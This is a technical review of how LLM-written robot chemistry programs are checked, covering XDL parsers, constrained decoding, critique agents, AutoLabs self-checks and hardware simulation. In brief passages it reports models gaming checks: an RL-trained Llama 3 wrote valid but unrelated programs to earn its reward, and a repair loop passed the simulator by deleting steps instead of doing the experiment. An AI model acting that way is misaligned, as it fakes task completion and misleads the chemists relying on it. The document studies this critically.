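The table counts errors rather than faulty programs. The 40 instructions took an average of 1.15 calls each, or 46 in total, and 40 of those must have been the final, successful calls. About six rejected drafts therefore produced all 116 errors in the second column. A single mistake can add many errors to the count, since a wrong vessel name causes an error in every step that uses the vessel.

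### ACRA's stricter parser

Whether a program counts as valid depends on what the verifier checks. CLAIRify's verifier did not require units. Chemists who examined the household programs found measurements without units, and Skreta and colleagues suggested adding a check for this later. The verifier also accepted `temp="boiling point"`, which has a permitted property name but no usable value.

Pagel and colleagues write that a substantial proportion of programs still had syntax errors when they used error feedback as in earlier work. This makes the figure of 105 out of 108 less impressive, because CLAIRify's own verifier decided which programs counted as valid.

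ACRA uses the parser from the XDL software itself, so the check before the run applies the same rules as the software that later reads the program. A separately written verifier can come to differ from the language or omit some of its rules. ACRA's modified version of the parser collects all syntax errors in a single pass. It also reports missing hardware or reagents and ill-defined units, such as a temperature given in a non-temperature unit.

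Collecting the errors matters because ACRA allows only six rounds. If a parser stopped at the first fault, working through the seven error messages in the methyl benzoate example would take seven rounds, even if the model fixed each fault on the first try, and the translation would fail. If the parser lists all seven together, a good model can correct them in one round. CLAIRify's verifier already returned lists, but the standard XDL parser had to be modified to do so.

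ACRA used this parser, example programs in the prompt and GPT-4o, and produced valid XDL for 99.33% of 150 procedures. The parser alone cannot account for the improvement over CLAIRify, because CLAIRify used a version of GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4o.

### Open-weight models

Many laboratories would prefer to run a model on their own computers, so that unpublished syntheses stay private and the robot does not depend on an outside service. This requires an open-weight model, which others can download from its developers. Pagel and colleagues tried two such models with up to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of GPT-4o, and neither produced any valid XDL.

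Smaller open models had done better in an earlier test. *ReFF* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models followed formatting rules, with XDL as one of ten tasks. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, wrote programs that compiled 13.3% of the time, and three other models wrote none that compiled. Falcon-7B-Instruct had the highest rate, 54.5%, even though it was the weakest model overall. GPT-3.5, the strongest overall, reached only 5.5%.

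Yao and colleagues attribute this reversal to the difference between following a format and doing the task well. A model can avoid most errors by writing a short, simple program, while one that tries to represent a full synthesis has many more chances to break a rule. They saw this when they trained Llama 3 with reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that compiled and penalising those that did not. The share of valid programs rose from 13.3% to 52.6%. But in the example they printed, the trained model wrote a short, valid program unrelated to the source procedure, which treats a compound with diazomethane, removes the solvent and purifies the product.

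Adding a verifier to a model does not guarantee valid programs. In the same study, a repair loop modelled on CLAIRify hardly helped. GPT-3.5 went from 5.5% to 5.9%, and Llama 3 stayed at 13.3%. This seems inconsistent with CLAIRify's success using a GPT-3 model from the same period. However, the prompts differed, and Yao and colleagues always took the model's most probable output, which may have made it repeat its mistakes.

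Smaller models have trouble keeping to even a short list of permitted actions. Rühle (2025), in *Natural Language Processing for Automated Workflow and Knowledge Graph Generation*, had Llama-3.1-8B convert about 1.6 million procedures into sequences of tagged actions, and told it to use only 23 tags, but it used 2,956. Some of the unwanted tags were reasonable synonyms, such as "chill" for "cool", more than a dozen were spellings of "lyophilise" (freeze-dry), and one was the chemical formula for zinc iodide. Unwanted tags appeared in 12.3% of the procedures.

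A revised prompt still left more than a thousand different tags. Rühle then gave the remaining cases to a 70-billion-parameter model, along with the first model's output and a list of the forbidden tags in it. That left a few hundred violations, which Rühle corrected by hand. Rühle introduced the larger model and the specific feedback together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Some of the forbidden tags turned out to be useful. The small model had used "repeat" 8,597 times, and Rühle added it to the permitted list. An "action does not exist" error can mean that the language lacks something chemists need. Forcing the model to choose a permitted action may then distort the procedure.

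More recent open models do better, at least on a related task. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) translated 30 protocols for ELISA, a common antibody test run in plates with many small wells. They scored each translation by the share of settings and commands that matched an expert's version, with a penalty for extra ones. Llama 4 Maverick scored about 0.4 at first and 0.7 to 0.8 after three attempts with feedback from another model. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, rose from 0.2 to between 0.35 and 0.4, while GPT-5 started at 0.998. These scores cannot be compared directly with ACRA's result, because they measure accuracy rather than validity and the output was not XDL.

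Choi and colleagues also reduced the amount of code the model had to write. Their model produces only a structured list of steps, and fixed rules turn each step into device commands. An instruction to wash the plate four times becomes 34 commands. This was faster and more accurate than having GPT-5 write the commands itself, because GPT-5 sometimes broke the machine's rules on pipette tips or positions. XDL has the same advantage because its compiler, rather than the model, adds the valve and pump movements.

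### Preventing invalid output

A repair loop lets the model make a mistake and then corrects it. Constrained decoding prevents the mistake while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. As *GrammarRL* (2026) describes the method, the software removes all tokens that the grammar forbids at that point and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

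new probability of a permitted token = its old probability / sum of the old probabilities of all permitted tokens

Suppose that, at the start of a step, a model gives Add a probability of 45%, Pour 35% and Transfer 20%. If XDL has no Pour action, the software sets Pour's probability to zero and rescales the other two, so Add rises to 45/65, or about 69%, and Transfer to about 31%. The program can then no longer contain Pour. The same method can rule out forbidden properties and missing units.

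The example also shows that the method can favor the wrong action. If the model was going to use Pour to move liquid from one vessel to another, the right XDL action is Transfer, but the rescaling makes Add more than twice as likely. After writing Add, the model must name a reagent, even though the liquid is a mixture already in a vessel. *GrammarRL* makes the general point that the method guarantees a valid form, but each choice takes account only of the next token. Choosing by the quality of the whole program would require calculating the total probability of all its valid continuations, which is usually impractical.

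The output can also be incomplete, because most such decoders ensure only that some valid ending exists. The model may reach its length limit before it gets there, with tags still open. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) estimates in advance how far each state of the text is from a valid ending, and discards continuations that would take too long to finish. Every output of this decoder follows the grammar. The paper tests it on JSON (a data format), SQL (a database language) and a notation for logical statements about time.

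Ordinary grammars cannot easily express the rule that a program must declare a vessel before using it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Synchromesh, a system that also enforces such rules during generation. For a known robot, it is simpler to build the vessel names from the hardware graph into the grammar. The model could then write "reactor" or "separator", but not "flask" if the graph has no flask.

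The survey also reports that a strict grammar for the final answer can weaken a model's reasoning. The remedy is to let the model reason freely first and apply the grammar only to the answer. A grammar for ACRA would have to be applied this way, because ACRA's model lists the chemicals and their roles and breaks the procedure into steps before it writes the final XDL.

Most chemistry systems check programs after generation rather than during it, and limited access to the models is one likely reason. *Text2Model* (2026), on translating text into MiniZinc, a language for optimisation problems, gives two reasons for the same choice. Companies restrict access to the token probabilities of closed models such as GPT, and the open models that provide these probabilities wrote worse MiniZinc.

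Constrained decoding is the obvious thing to try for a laboratory that has to use an open model. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) found that it improved functional correctness as well as syntax in C++ code, JSON and descriptions of molecules. However, with constrained decoding, even a model that translated the procedure wrongly would get a perfect score on the validity check, so the check would no longer help to identify weak translations.

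### Valid programs that are still wrong

Skreta and colleagues asked chemists to mark the faults in programs that had already passed the verifier. The chemists sorted the faults into missing actions, missing parameters, wrong actions, wrong parameters, ambiguous values and other errors. CLAIRify did at least as well as SynthReader in four of the six categories, but had more wrong actions.

One recurring fault was to use a vessel for a second purpose without washing it. For methyl benzoate, assume that the hardware list does include a flask, and that the flask holds the sodium bicarbonate solution. A program could contain these two steps, with the extraction between them:

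```xml
<Transfer from_vessel="flask" to_vessel="reactor" volume="50 mL"/>
...
<Transfer from_vessel="separator" to_vessel="flask" volume="90 mL"/>
```

Both steps are valid, but the second puts the ethyl acetate containing the product into a flask still wet with bicarbonate solution. This would probably do little harm here, since a later drying step could remove the water. In a water-sensitive reaction, the same mistake could ruin the product.

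Skreta and colleagues propose checking that programs do not reuse vessels before cleaning them, but a simple rule would cause many false alarms. The reactor in the example receives benzoic acid, methanol, sulfuric acid and bicarbonate one after another, and it must not be washed in between. Requiring a wash only after a vessel has been emptied would work better, but it would still cause false alarms during the three extractions, when the separator can be emptied and refilled without a wash. To handle such cases correctly, the verifier would have to track what each vessel contains and what the chemist intends to do with it.

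The other example is the word "dry". After an extraction, procedures often say to dry the solution over magnesium sulfate, a salt that takes up traces of water while the solution stays liquid. CLAIRify translated this as a Dry step, but the instruction calls for passing the solution through a short cartridge of magnesium sulfate, which SynthReader's rules appear to have covered. XDL's Dry action is meant for solids. On a robot that dries with a vacuum, it could evaporate the ethyl acetate instead of removing the water from it.

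The verifier reports no error, because Dry is on the list of actions and the step has the right properties. The words "solution" and "over magnesium sulfate" reveal the mistake, but they are in the source procedure, which the validity check does not use.

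## Comparing the program with the written procedure

The mistake with "dry over magnesium sulfate" is easy to see when you compare the program with the original sentence. The discrepancy check makes this comparison for the whole procedure.

### Matching operations with steps

The check should start from the written procedure, because reading the program alone won't reveal a missing step. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) describes agents that extract reactions from the figures in chemistry papers, and its auditing instructions also start from the source. The auditor first lists and counts what the figure contains. It then compares this list with the output, looks for missing, extra, duplicate and wrongly labelled items, and reports only what it can point to in the figure.

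For methyl benzoate, the inventory contains seven operations. Suppose a model's program leaves out the cooling and adds the bicarbonate after the extraction instead of before it:

| Operation in the text | Program step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5.0 g benzoic acid | 1 | Match |
| Add 50 mL methanol | 2 | Match |
| Add 1 mL sulfuric acid | 3 | Match |
| Reflux for 2 hours | 4 | Match |
| Cool | – | Missing |
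| Neutralise with 50 mL bicarbonate solution | 6 | Misordered |
| Extract three times with 30 mL ethyl acetate | 5 | Match |

Without the cooling step, the robot pumps ethyl acetate into methanol that is still near its boiling point. The extraction then fails, because ethyl acetate and methanol mix completely and the reaction has produced less than 1 mL of water. A separate layer can form only when the robot adds the bicarbonate solution, after the extraction step.

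Operations in the text and steps in the program don't always match one to one. "Dissolve 5.0 g benzoic acid in 50 mL methanol" becomes two Add steps, while three extractions may become a single step with a repeat count. A program may also need steps that aren't in the text, such as starting the stirrer. A change of order isn't always a fault. The robot can add the methanol before the benzoic acid without affecting the result, but it has to neutralise before it extracts. A good check therefore has to account for which operations depend on each other, and that takes some understanding of the chemistry.

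### ACRA's critique agent

ACRA uses a language model for this comparison. Its critique agent receives the source procedure and the XDL program, and is told to find steps in the text that the program omits or gets wrong. Pagel and colleagues call the agent vital because it finds missing and misordered steps in programs that the robot could run without trouble.

The agent also reports instructions that XDL cannot express. Otherwise it might list the same instruction as missing in every round until the translation failed. Pagel's group collected 350 such instructions and grouped them into 26 suggestions for new XDL features. These include control over heating and cooling rates, and automated thin-layer chromatography, a quick test of whether a reaction has finished.

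Of the 149 procedures that became valid XDL in the main test, 142 also passed the critique agent and the simulation. Pagel and colleagues do not report how many of the other seven failed each check. The critique agent passed programs in which it found no remaining fault, so the 142 could include programs with faults it missed.

A better test of the agent is to remove it and have people judge the programs. The group did this with eight procedures and concluded that the agent was effective. They show the result in a chart but give no figures in the text. Eight procedures are enough to reveal a large effect, but too few to estimate how often the agent misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

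### Self-checks in AutoLabs

AutoLabs turns a scientist's description of an experiment into steps for Big Kahuna, a commercial robot that prepares many small samples at once. It can check the steps in one of two ways before showing them to the user.

The guided self-check runs seven prompts in turn, each for a common kind of mistake. They cover units, unnecessary steps, waiting times, plate layouts, solvents, transfers between plates, and the format of each addition. The unguided self-check uses a single prompt, which gives a reasoning model, o3-mini, the whole conversation, the system's instructions and the finished steps, and asks it to find any mistakes. The model can correct the steps up to five times and stops when it finds nothing more to change. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) quotes Gihan Panapitiya, who led the work, as saying that the self-check can repeat until the system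 is "confident that the protocol contains no remaining errors", but this confidence is the model's own judgement of its work.

Panapitiya and colleagues tested 20 configurations of AutoLabs on five experiments, ten times each and without human help. They had written a reference protocol of 6 to 21 steps for each experiment. Software reduced every step to an action, its object and a plate (for example, "Add, methanol, Plate 1") and paired it with the closest step in the reference, allowing for small differences in spelling. It then calculated:

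precision = matched steps / steps in the generated protocol

recall = matched steps / steps in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 1 means the two protocols contain the same steps. The Spearman correlation measures how well the order of the matched steps agrees. To score the amounts, the group divided the typical error by the range of the correct values. If the correct amounts run from 0 to 1,000 µL, a result of 0.03 means a typical error of about 30 µL.

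Guided self-checks consistently raised the F1 of configurations that used a reasoning model throughout, but unguided self-checks were better at correcting amounts. The unguided checks reduced the error by 37% for a single agent without reasoning and by more than 50% for all the other configurations, compared with the basic version of each. The checking may not account for all of this improvement. The basic versions also lacked AutoLabs' calculation tools, and Panapitiya's group acknowledges that the reasoning model behind the unguided check probably played a decisive part.

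Both checks also had side effects. The unguided check lowered the F1 score, mainly because it split one addition of water into several. The total amount of water could still be right, but the robot had more steps to carry out. Similar redundant additions appeared with the guided check when only one agent used a reasoning model, even though one of the check's seven prompts is meant to remove unnecessary steps.

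The best configurations reached an F1 of about 0.87 and an amount error of about 0.03. It is hard to tell from scores like these whether an experiment would work. The faulty methyl benzoate program would ruin the extraction, yet by the same formulas it has a precision of 6/6 and a recall of 6/7, which gives an F1 of 0.92, and its order score is 0.94.

A valid procedure can also receive a low score. In one AutoLabs experiment, the reference protocol added water and ammonia first, while AutoLabs added them last. Panapitiya and colleagues considered both orders scientifically valid, but the order score averaged only 0.61. When they changed the reference to match AutoLabs's order, the average rose to 0.93. Overall scores are useful for comparing systems, but a check before a run has to report each discrepancy separately.

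AutoLabs also had trouble with the cooling step. About half of its protocols left out cooling to 25 °C after heating when the request did not mention it, but almost all included it when the request did. This supports completing the text before translating it. It also shows a gap in the guided check, since none of its seven prompts involves listing the requested operations and checking for each one.

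PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) gives no error rates and reports that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully "in every instance". That claim is too generous given the missing cooling steps, at least for the runs without human help.

### Justified departures from the text

A program should sometimes differ from the written procedure. ACRA's robot runs include three such differences, and each complicates the discrepancy check in a different way.

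Where the German procedure called for lifting the flask halfway out of the oil bath, ACRA lowered the temperature to 50 °C, which Pagel and colleagues consider true to the purpose of the step. The two actions are not quite equivalent, because lifting the flask reduces the heating at once, while a bath with a lower setting takes time to cool. The procedure also gives no temperature for a half-lifted flask, so 50 °C is an estimate.

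Replacing a pH adjustment with a fixed volume is riskier, because the pH can change sharply near the neutral point. For example, neutralizing 40 mL of 1 mol/L hydrochloric acid takes 40 mL of 1 mol/L sodium hydroxide. The pH is still about 2 after 39 mL, but about 12 after 41 mL. A 1 mL error in the estimate could leave the product in the wrong layer or destroy a sensitive compound, so ACRA was right to label the step as not precisely executable.

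In the remaining case, the change corrected the text itself. ACRA read a 2017 article by Rokade and Bhate on making sugar derivatives in a deep eutectic solvent, a mixture that melts at a much lower temperature than its ingredients. It extracted five procedures, classed two as general methods and three as executable, and turned one of the executable ones into a 22-step program. That procedure makes methyl 4,6-O-benzylidene-α-D-glucopyranoside, a form of glucose in which a ring-shaped group protects two of the oxygen atoms.

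The article calls for 30 extractions with 20 mL of ethyl acetate each, or 600 mL in total. ACRA changed 30 to 3 without being instructed to, relying on the rest of the article and on earlier translations in its prompt.

When the starting materials did not react on the robot, Pagel and colleagues had to find out whether ACRA's correction had caused the failure. A synthetic chemist repeated the synthesis with different equipment, following the published procedure closely, and it failed again. After three runs with varying hardware, the group classed the procedure as not reproducible without substantial changes or more detail. ACRA's correction reduced the number of extractions, which come after the reaction, so it could have lost product but could not have stopped it from forming.

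However, the failure also left no product to extract, so nobody tested the correction. Three is the more likely number, but whether it is enough depends on how the product divides between the two layers. If the water layer is also 20 mL and the product is five times as concentrated in the ethyl acetate as in the water, three extractions leave less than 1% behind. If the product is instead ten times as concentrated in the water, which is possible for a sugar, three extractions leave 75% behind and thirty leave about 6%, so thirty would have been correct.

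### Recording the changes

A strict critique agent would flag all three changes, and the repair loop might then restore the 30 extractions. A lenient agent might accept them along with changes that the model made by accident. The way out is to require a record of every deliberate change and to treat any difference without a record as an error. For ACRA's cases, the core of the record could look like this:

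| Written text | Program | Reason | Measurement that would test the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift flask halfway out of oil bath | Lower temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C | Robot cannot lift the flask | Temperature of the liquid |
| Adjust the pH | Add an estimated volume | Platform has no pH control | pH after the addition |
| Extract 30 times with 20 mL | Extract 3 times with 20 mL | Suspected misprint | Product left in the water layer |

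The record should quote the original wording exactly, so that a chemist can reverse the change. For example, a laboratory with a pH probe should use the original instruction instead of another robot's workaround. The record should also state who or what proposed the change and who approved it, because a model's guess that a number is a misprint deserves less trust than a correction from the article's authors.

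Such records also matter in ACRA because it adds successful translations to the library of examples for later prompts. If the library contains an unexplained change from 30 extractions to 3, a model may treat any large number of extractions as a misprint, even in a procedure that needs that many.

### When the writer and the critic make the same mistake

ACRA's translating agent and its critique agent both use GPT-4o. If the model interprets "dry" as "evaporate the solvent", it may write the wrong step and then approve it during the critique as matching the text. Separate prompts provide a second chance to catch a slip but no new knowledge.

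One AutoLabs experiment used ethylene carbonate as a 1% solution, but models without reasoning treated the solution as the pure substance. A 500 µL sample containing 0.4% ethylene carbonate needs 2 µL of the pure substance, or 200 µL of the 1% solution. A model that treats the solution as pure would have the robot dispense only 2 µL of it, a hundredth of the right amount. Checking the multiplication again would not reveal the misunderstanding, because the multiplication is correct. In tests on this experiment, reasoning models reduced the error in amounts by 82% for single agents and 89% for groups of agents.

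Using a different model as the critic is one possible remedy. *LeMat-Synth* (Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues, 2025) compared four models as judges of synthesis procedures that models had extracted from papers on inorganic materials. Gemini 3 Flash clearly favoured its own extractions, scoring them 1.28 points higher than those of other models on a five-point scale. After a comparison with human scores, 0.44 points of that gap remained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 showed hardly any such preference, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was, if anything, harsher on its own work.

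Changing the judge removes this bias but does not guarantee good judgement. Lederbauer and colleagues also measured how closely each model's scores agreed with those of human experts, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for none. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.28, while Gemini 3 Flash reached only 0.07. The standard errors are 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking could change with more data. Agreeing on an overall score is also harder than agreeing that a cooling step is missing. Still, agreement this low gives little reason to let any one model decide alone whether a program is faithful.

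A critic that reads the writer's reasoning may simply accept it. *ERAF4XRD* (2026) describes a system that collects X-ray diffraction data from papers. The system deletes all traces of the earlier agents' work before validation and can use a different model for that stage. Its validating agent may keep a piece of information only if it provides supporting evidence from the paper. An equivalent rule for synthesis programs would require the critic to quote the sentence in the written procedure that supports each step.

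Structured comparison relies less on the critic's overall impression. The best evidence for it here is indirect. AutoLabs' separate questions improved the steps, while its general review made them worse. Some comparisons need no language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, had GPT-4o replace the chemical names in patent procedures with codes. They then reconstructed each paragraph, counted the changes needed to turn it back into the original, and discarded the procedure if there were too many. GPT-4o's misunderstandings of chemistry can't affect how the changes are counted.

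Fixed rules also miss some errors. A rule could require every quantity in the source procedure to appear in the program, which would catch a missing reagent or a changed reaction time. But the faulty methyl benzoate program would pass because it contains every number in the text. The instruction "cool" has no number, and moving the bicarbonate step does not change its volume. Rules for quantities therefore work best alongside an ordered list of operations.

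Expert review adds knowledge that the models may lack. In the AutoLabs tests, a systems engineer who knew the robot well improved both the steps and the amounts in most experiments. The engineer still missed an omitted stirring command in one experiment, caps and stirring rates assigned to the wrong plates in another, and an unnecessary delay in a third. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that an expert concentrating on the chemical additions can easily overlook such details. The test involved only one expert, so it cannot show how often experts miss these errors.

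Three data scientists and software engineers also worked with AutoLabs, answering its questions but not correcting its mistakes. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the results were less precise than when AutoLabs worked alone. A human reviewer is therefore useful only with the right expertise. Such a reviewer would probably miss fewer mistakes with a table of matched operations than with just the program.

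### Procedures without an independent source

All of these methods need a source procedure that exists independently of the model, and sometimes there is none. QFANG, the system that Liu's group built, receives only a reaction equation, which shows the starting materials and the product, and writes the full procedure from that. Software can still compare a robot program with QFANG's procedure, but this tests only the translation from procedure to program. If QFANG left the sulfuric acid out of a methyl benzoate synthesis, a program that also left it out would match perfectly.

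To evaluate QFANG, Liu and colleagues used reactions for which a patent already described a procedure. GPT-5 compared each generated procedure with the patent's version and gave it a score out of 100. They tested this judge by planting faults in the patent procedures:

| Change to the patent procedure | Average score |
|---|---|
| Harmless changes, such as "MeOH" for "methanol" | 90.5 |
| Two critical steps swapped | 39.7 |
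| A key reagent replaced with a nonsensical one | 39.1 |
| Both faults | 26.8 |

The judge clearly distinguished harmless changes from serious ones. But a nonsensical reagent is easier to spot than a plausible wrong one, and the judge was given the patent procedure. For a new reaction, it would have no patent or other reference.

QFANG itself scored 78.2. Such scores are harder to interpret because a departure from the reference can also be an improvement. In one patent, a reaction used about five equivalents of an isocyanate, a highly reactive compound, and yielded only 4%. QFANG proposed less isocyanate, a catalyst and a different solvent. Liu and colleagues present this as the correction of a flawed procedure. The chemical argument is reasonable, but they report no laboratory test of it. In its reasoning, QFANG also specified 1.2 equivalents of the isocyanate, but its procedure uses 0.43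 mmol for 0.39 mmol of the other reactant, which is 1.1 equivalents. A simple calculation would have caught this small discrepancy.

Some checks are still possible when a model wrote the procedure and there is no source to compare it with. Software can test whether the procedure uses every starting material in the equation, whether masses agree with amounts in moles, and whether the model's stated reasoning matches the steps. A chemist can compare the procedure with published ones for similar reactions. These checks don't show that the reaction will work, so the program should be labeled to say that a model wrote the procedure and no one has tried it.

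A published procedure is not always an independent source. Lederbauer and colleagues warn that the growing number of partly or wholly AI-generated manuscripts increases the risk of extracting procedures that nobody performed. They keep the publication and date with every record so that users can exclude papers they do not trust.

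## Simulating the program within the platform's limits

The methyl benzoate procedure gives no flask size, so comparing the program with the text cannot show that the flask is too small. Hardware-constrained simulation can reveal such faults because it runs the program on a model of the platform that represents the liquids and devices as numbers.

### How the simulator runs a program

As in compilation, the software first matches the program's vessels to the hardware graph. The match can be loose. When Mehr and colleagues made lidocaine, their software selected a jacketed filter as the reactor because that module could also heat, stir and hold the mixture.

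Next, the software finds a route for each transfer. Rohrbach and colleagues describe a typical Chemputer backbone as six pumps and six valves. Each valve connects to a pump, a waste container, its neighbouring valves, and three or four bottles or modules. Part of a backbone might look like this:

```
methanol       sulfuric acid      reactor
   │                 │               │
valve 1 ───────── valve 2 ─────── valve 3
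   │                 │               │
pump 1            pump 2          pump 3
```

To add methanol, the software searches the graph for a path and finds one through valves 1, 2 and 3. If the graph had no line between valve 3 and the reactor, the search would fail and the software would report that the transfer is impossible.

The simulator then goes through the steps in order and updates its record of the platform, called the state, after each one. Rohrbach and colleagues treat the real platform the same way, as a machine that is always in one well-defined state and moves to the next through a defined operation. The real platform has sensors that detect what happened, whereas a simulator has to calculate the result.

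A basic simulator needs four kinds of state variable:

| Variable | What changes it | What the simulator tests |
|---|---|---|
| Volume in each vessel | Transfers | Between zero and the vessel's capacity |
| Temperature of each vessel | Heating, cooling, mixing | Within the range of the device and vessel |
| Contents of each vessel | Transfers and separations | The substance a step needs is there |
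| Status of each device | Commands | The device is present, free and ready |

When a volume v moves from vessel A to vessel B, simple update rules are:

```
volume in A       =  old volume in A − v
volume in B       =  old volume in B + v
substance moved   =  amount in A × v / old volume in A
temperature of B  =  (old volume in B × old temperature of B
                      + v × temperature of A) / new volume in B
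```

For a heating step, the simulator tests whether the target temperature is within range and then records it as the vessel's temperature. It also updates the status of devices. Picking up a pipette tip changes the pipette's status from "no tip" to "tip attached", and a later step can draw liquid only if a tip is attached.

The order of the steps matters because each one starts from the state the last one left. Suppose the ethyl acetate bottle contains 80 mL and each extraction uses 30 mL. The first extraction leaves 50 mL and the second leaves 20 mL, so the third fails, even though the three steps are identical.

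These rules are approximations. The temperature rule assumes that all liquids hold the same amount of heat per millilitre. If a program skipped the cooling step and added 50 mL of bicarbonate solution at 25 °C to the 51 mL of hot methanol mixture at 65 °C, the rule would give 45 °C. Water holds about twice as much as methanol, so the actual temperature would be closer to 38 °C, before counting the heat of neutralisation. This error doesn't matter if the limit is 60 °C, but it does if a compound decomposes at 40 °C.

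The rule for contents assumes an even mixture, which is wrong once the liquid has separated into layers. In the first methyl benzoate extraction, 30 mL of the 131 mL in the vessel is ethyl acetate, so the rule gives 23% as the share of the product in that layer. If the product is five times as concentrated in ethyl acetate as in water, the correct share is about 60%. ChemGymRL's *Vessel*, a tutorial for a simulated chemistry laboratory, shows one way to handle this. Its software vessel records how much of each dissolved substance is in each solvent, so the layers can have different contents.

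### A vessel that overflows

Suppose the platform has a 100 mL reactor with an outlet at the bottom, and the program uses it for the whole methyl benzoate synthesis, including the extractions. Ignoring the volume of the solid benzoic acid, the simulator calculates these totals:

| Step | Total volume | 100 mL vessel | 250 mL vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 50 mL methanol | 50 mL | 50% full | 20% full |
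| Add 1 mL sulfuric acid | 51 mL | 51% full | 20% full |
| Heat to 65 °C, then cool to 25 °C | 51 mL | 51% full | 20% full |
| Add 50 mL bicarbonate solution | 101 mL | Overfull | 40% full |
| Add first 30 mL ethyl acetate | 131 mL | Overfull | 52% full |

The vessel has to hold 50 + 1 + 50 + 30 = 131 mL. The program is valid and faithful to the text, and no single addition is larger than 50 mL. A simulator catches the overflow only if it adds up the volumes and the graph includes the vessel's capacity.

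Stopping at the first error can lead to an extra round of repair, as it can with the parser. If the simulator reported only that a 100 mL vessel held 101 mL, a language model could reasonably choose a 125 mL vessel, which would overflow at the next step. For an overflow, the simulator can avoid this by continuing the run and reporting the highest volume. After a failed transfer, however, the later steps would start from a state that could never occur, and the simulator would report errors caused only by the failed transfer.

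The right repair is to use a 250 mL vessel. If the platform has one, the software only needs to assign the reactor to it. Otherwise, someone has to fit a larger vessel and update the graph. The program still matches the source procedure because the procedure does not specify a vessel.

If no larger vessel is available, the chemist can scale down every amount and accept less product. A model could also pass the simulation by reducing the bicarbonate solution from 50 mL to 19 mL, which brings the total to exactly 100 mL. But 19 mL of saturated solution would neutralise only about 60% of the sulfuric acid. Running the discrepancy check again should catch this problem.

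A vessel's full capacity is also too high a limit, because boiling, stirring and any foam from the carbon dioxide that the bicarbonate releases need free space. In Intelligen's *Batch Vessel Operations Volumes Tab*, part of the manual for an industrial process simulator, the default maximum is 90% of the vessel's volume and the default minimum is 15%. Users can change or ignore both limits. For a 250 mL vessel, these defaults allow between 37.5 and 225 mL, so every stage of the synthesis fits. In a 500 mL vessel, the 51 mL reaction mixture would be below the minimum, at about 10% of the volume, and a stirrer or temperature probe might not reach it.

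The margin also allows for small errors in the totals. Mixing 50 mL of methanol with 50 mL of water makes only about 96 mL, but the dissolved benzoic acid adds a few millilitres, so the simulated total of 101 mL could be slightly too high or too low.

### What ACRA's simulation catches

In ACRA's third stage, the software maps the XDL program to a predefined graph of a Chemputer or an OT-2 and runs the steps in simulation. Pagel and colleagues modified the Chemputer's XDL software to do this mapping automatically. This stage catches errors such as temperatures or rotation speeds outside the permitted range.

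Finding either error takes only one step of the program and one entry in the graph, which, as Rohrbach and colleagues note, stores each device's temperature limits. An overflow, however, depends on everything added to the vessel earlier. Pagel and colleagues do not include vessel capacity in their examples, although XDL was designed to support such a check. Mehr and colleagues say that XDL keeps a model of the hardware and the chemicals in it at every point in the procedure. A laboratory that wants to rely on the simulation to prevent spills should first test it with a program known to overflow.

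Pagel and colleagues write that their checks help to confirm that a program can run but "do not guarantee its completeness or accuracy". A few sentences later, they describe the 142 programs that passed every check as having ensured accuracy and executability. The first statement is better supported. A simulator can detect steps that break the limits in its model, but a run without errors shows only that the program broke none of those limits.

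The six syntheses that the group ran are the only direct evidence of how often programs that pass in the simulation also run on the hardware. The robots ran all six programs, including the one for the sugar derivative that did not react. That is encouraging, but even if one program in ten failed on the hardware, all six would still run about half the time. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of programs that language models write for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers, note that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation transfers to the real machine.

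### The Opentrons simulator

Opentrons supplies a simulator that runs OT-2 Python scripts without the robot. ACRA's simulation uses a hardware graph that the language model cannot change, but an Opentrons script contains its own deck layout. If the model puts a plate in slot 3, the simulator accepts that layout, and the user has to set up the deck to match.

An early test of using this simulator in a repair loop dates from spring 2023. Inagaki, Kato and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for scripts that replace the liquid in which cells grow. Some prompts listed every step and the exact type of plate, while others gave only the goal and general information about the equipment. Software returned each error message from the simulator to the model, for up to five rounds in all:

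| Prompt | Model | Passed in round 1 | Passed within 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | GPT-3.5 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Every step | GPT-4 | 13 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| Goal only | GPT-3.5 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Goal only | GPT-4 | 3 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

Some of GPT-4's failures occurred because OpenAI's service was too busy to reply. Excluding those sessions, its success rates were 100% with detailed prompts and 92% with goals.

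The simulator often caught errors that a validity check would catch. Of the 38 failed scripts that GPT-3.5 wrote from detailed prompts, half had Python syntax errors, and only five had the error that the simulator gives when the script is correct but the experiment is infeasible. More of the scripts may have contained infeasible steps, since a script with a syntax error fails before it reaches them.

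Inagaki and colleagues counted a script as successful if the simulator finished without an error. This measure proved inadequate when they tried a longer procedure, a test of how many cells survive exposure to a substance. The final script passed, but a close reading showed that it avoided the errors without carrying out the experiment as instructed. A repair loop accepts any change that removes the error message, and the easiest change is often to delete the step that caused it.

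Both models are now old, but the distinction between a run without errors and a correct result still matters. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models on 1,078 chemistry tasks with real research software. In 100 of the tasks, the model had to turn a written procedure into a structured protocol. It could check equipment, volumes and pipetting steps with the Opentrons simulator and PyLabRobot, an open-source package for controlling laboratory robots. These tasks were scored by comparing the protocol's components, amounts, conditions and later processing steps with a reference.

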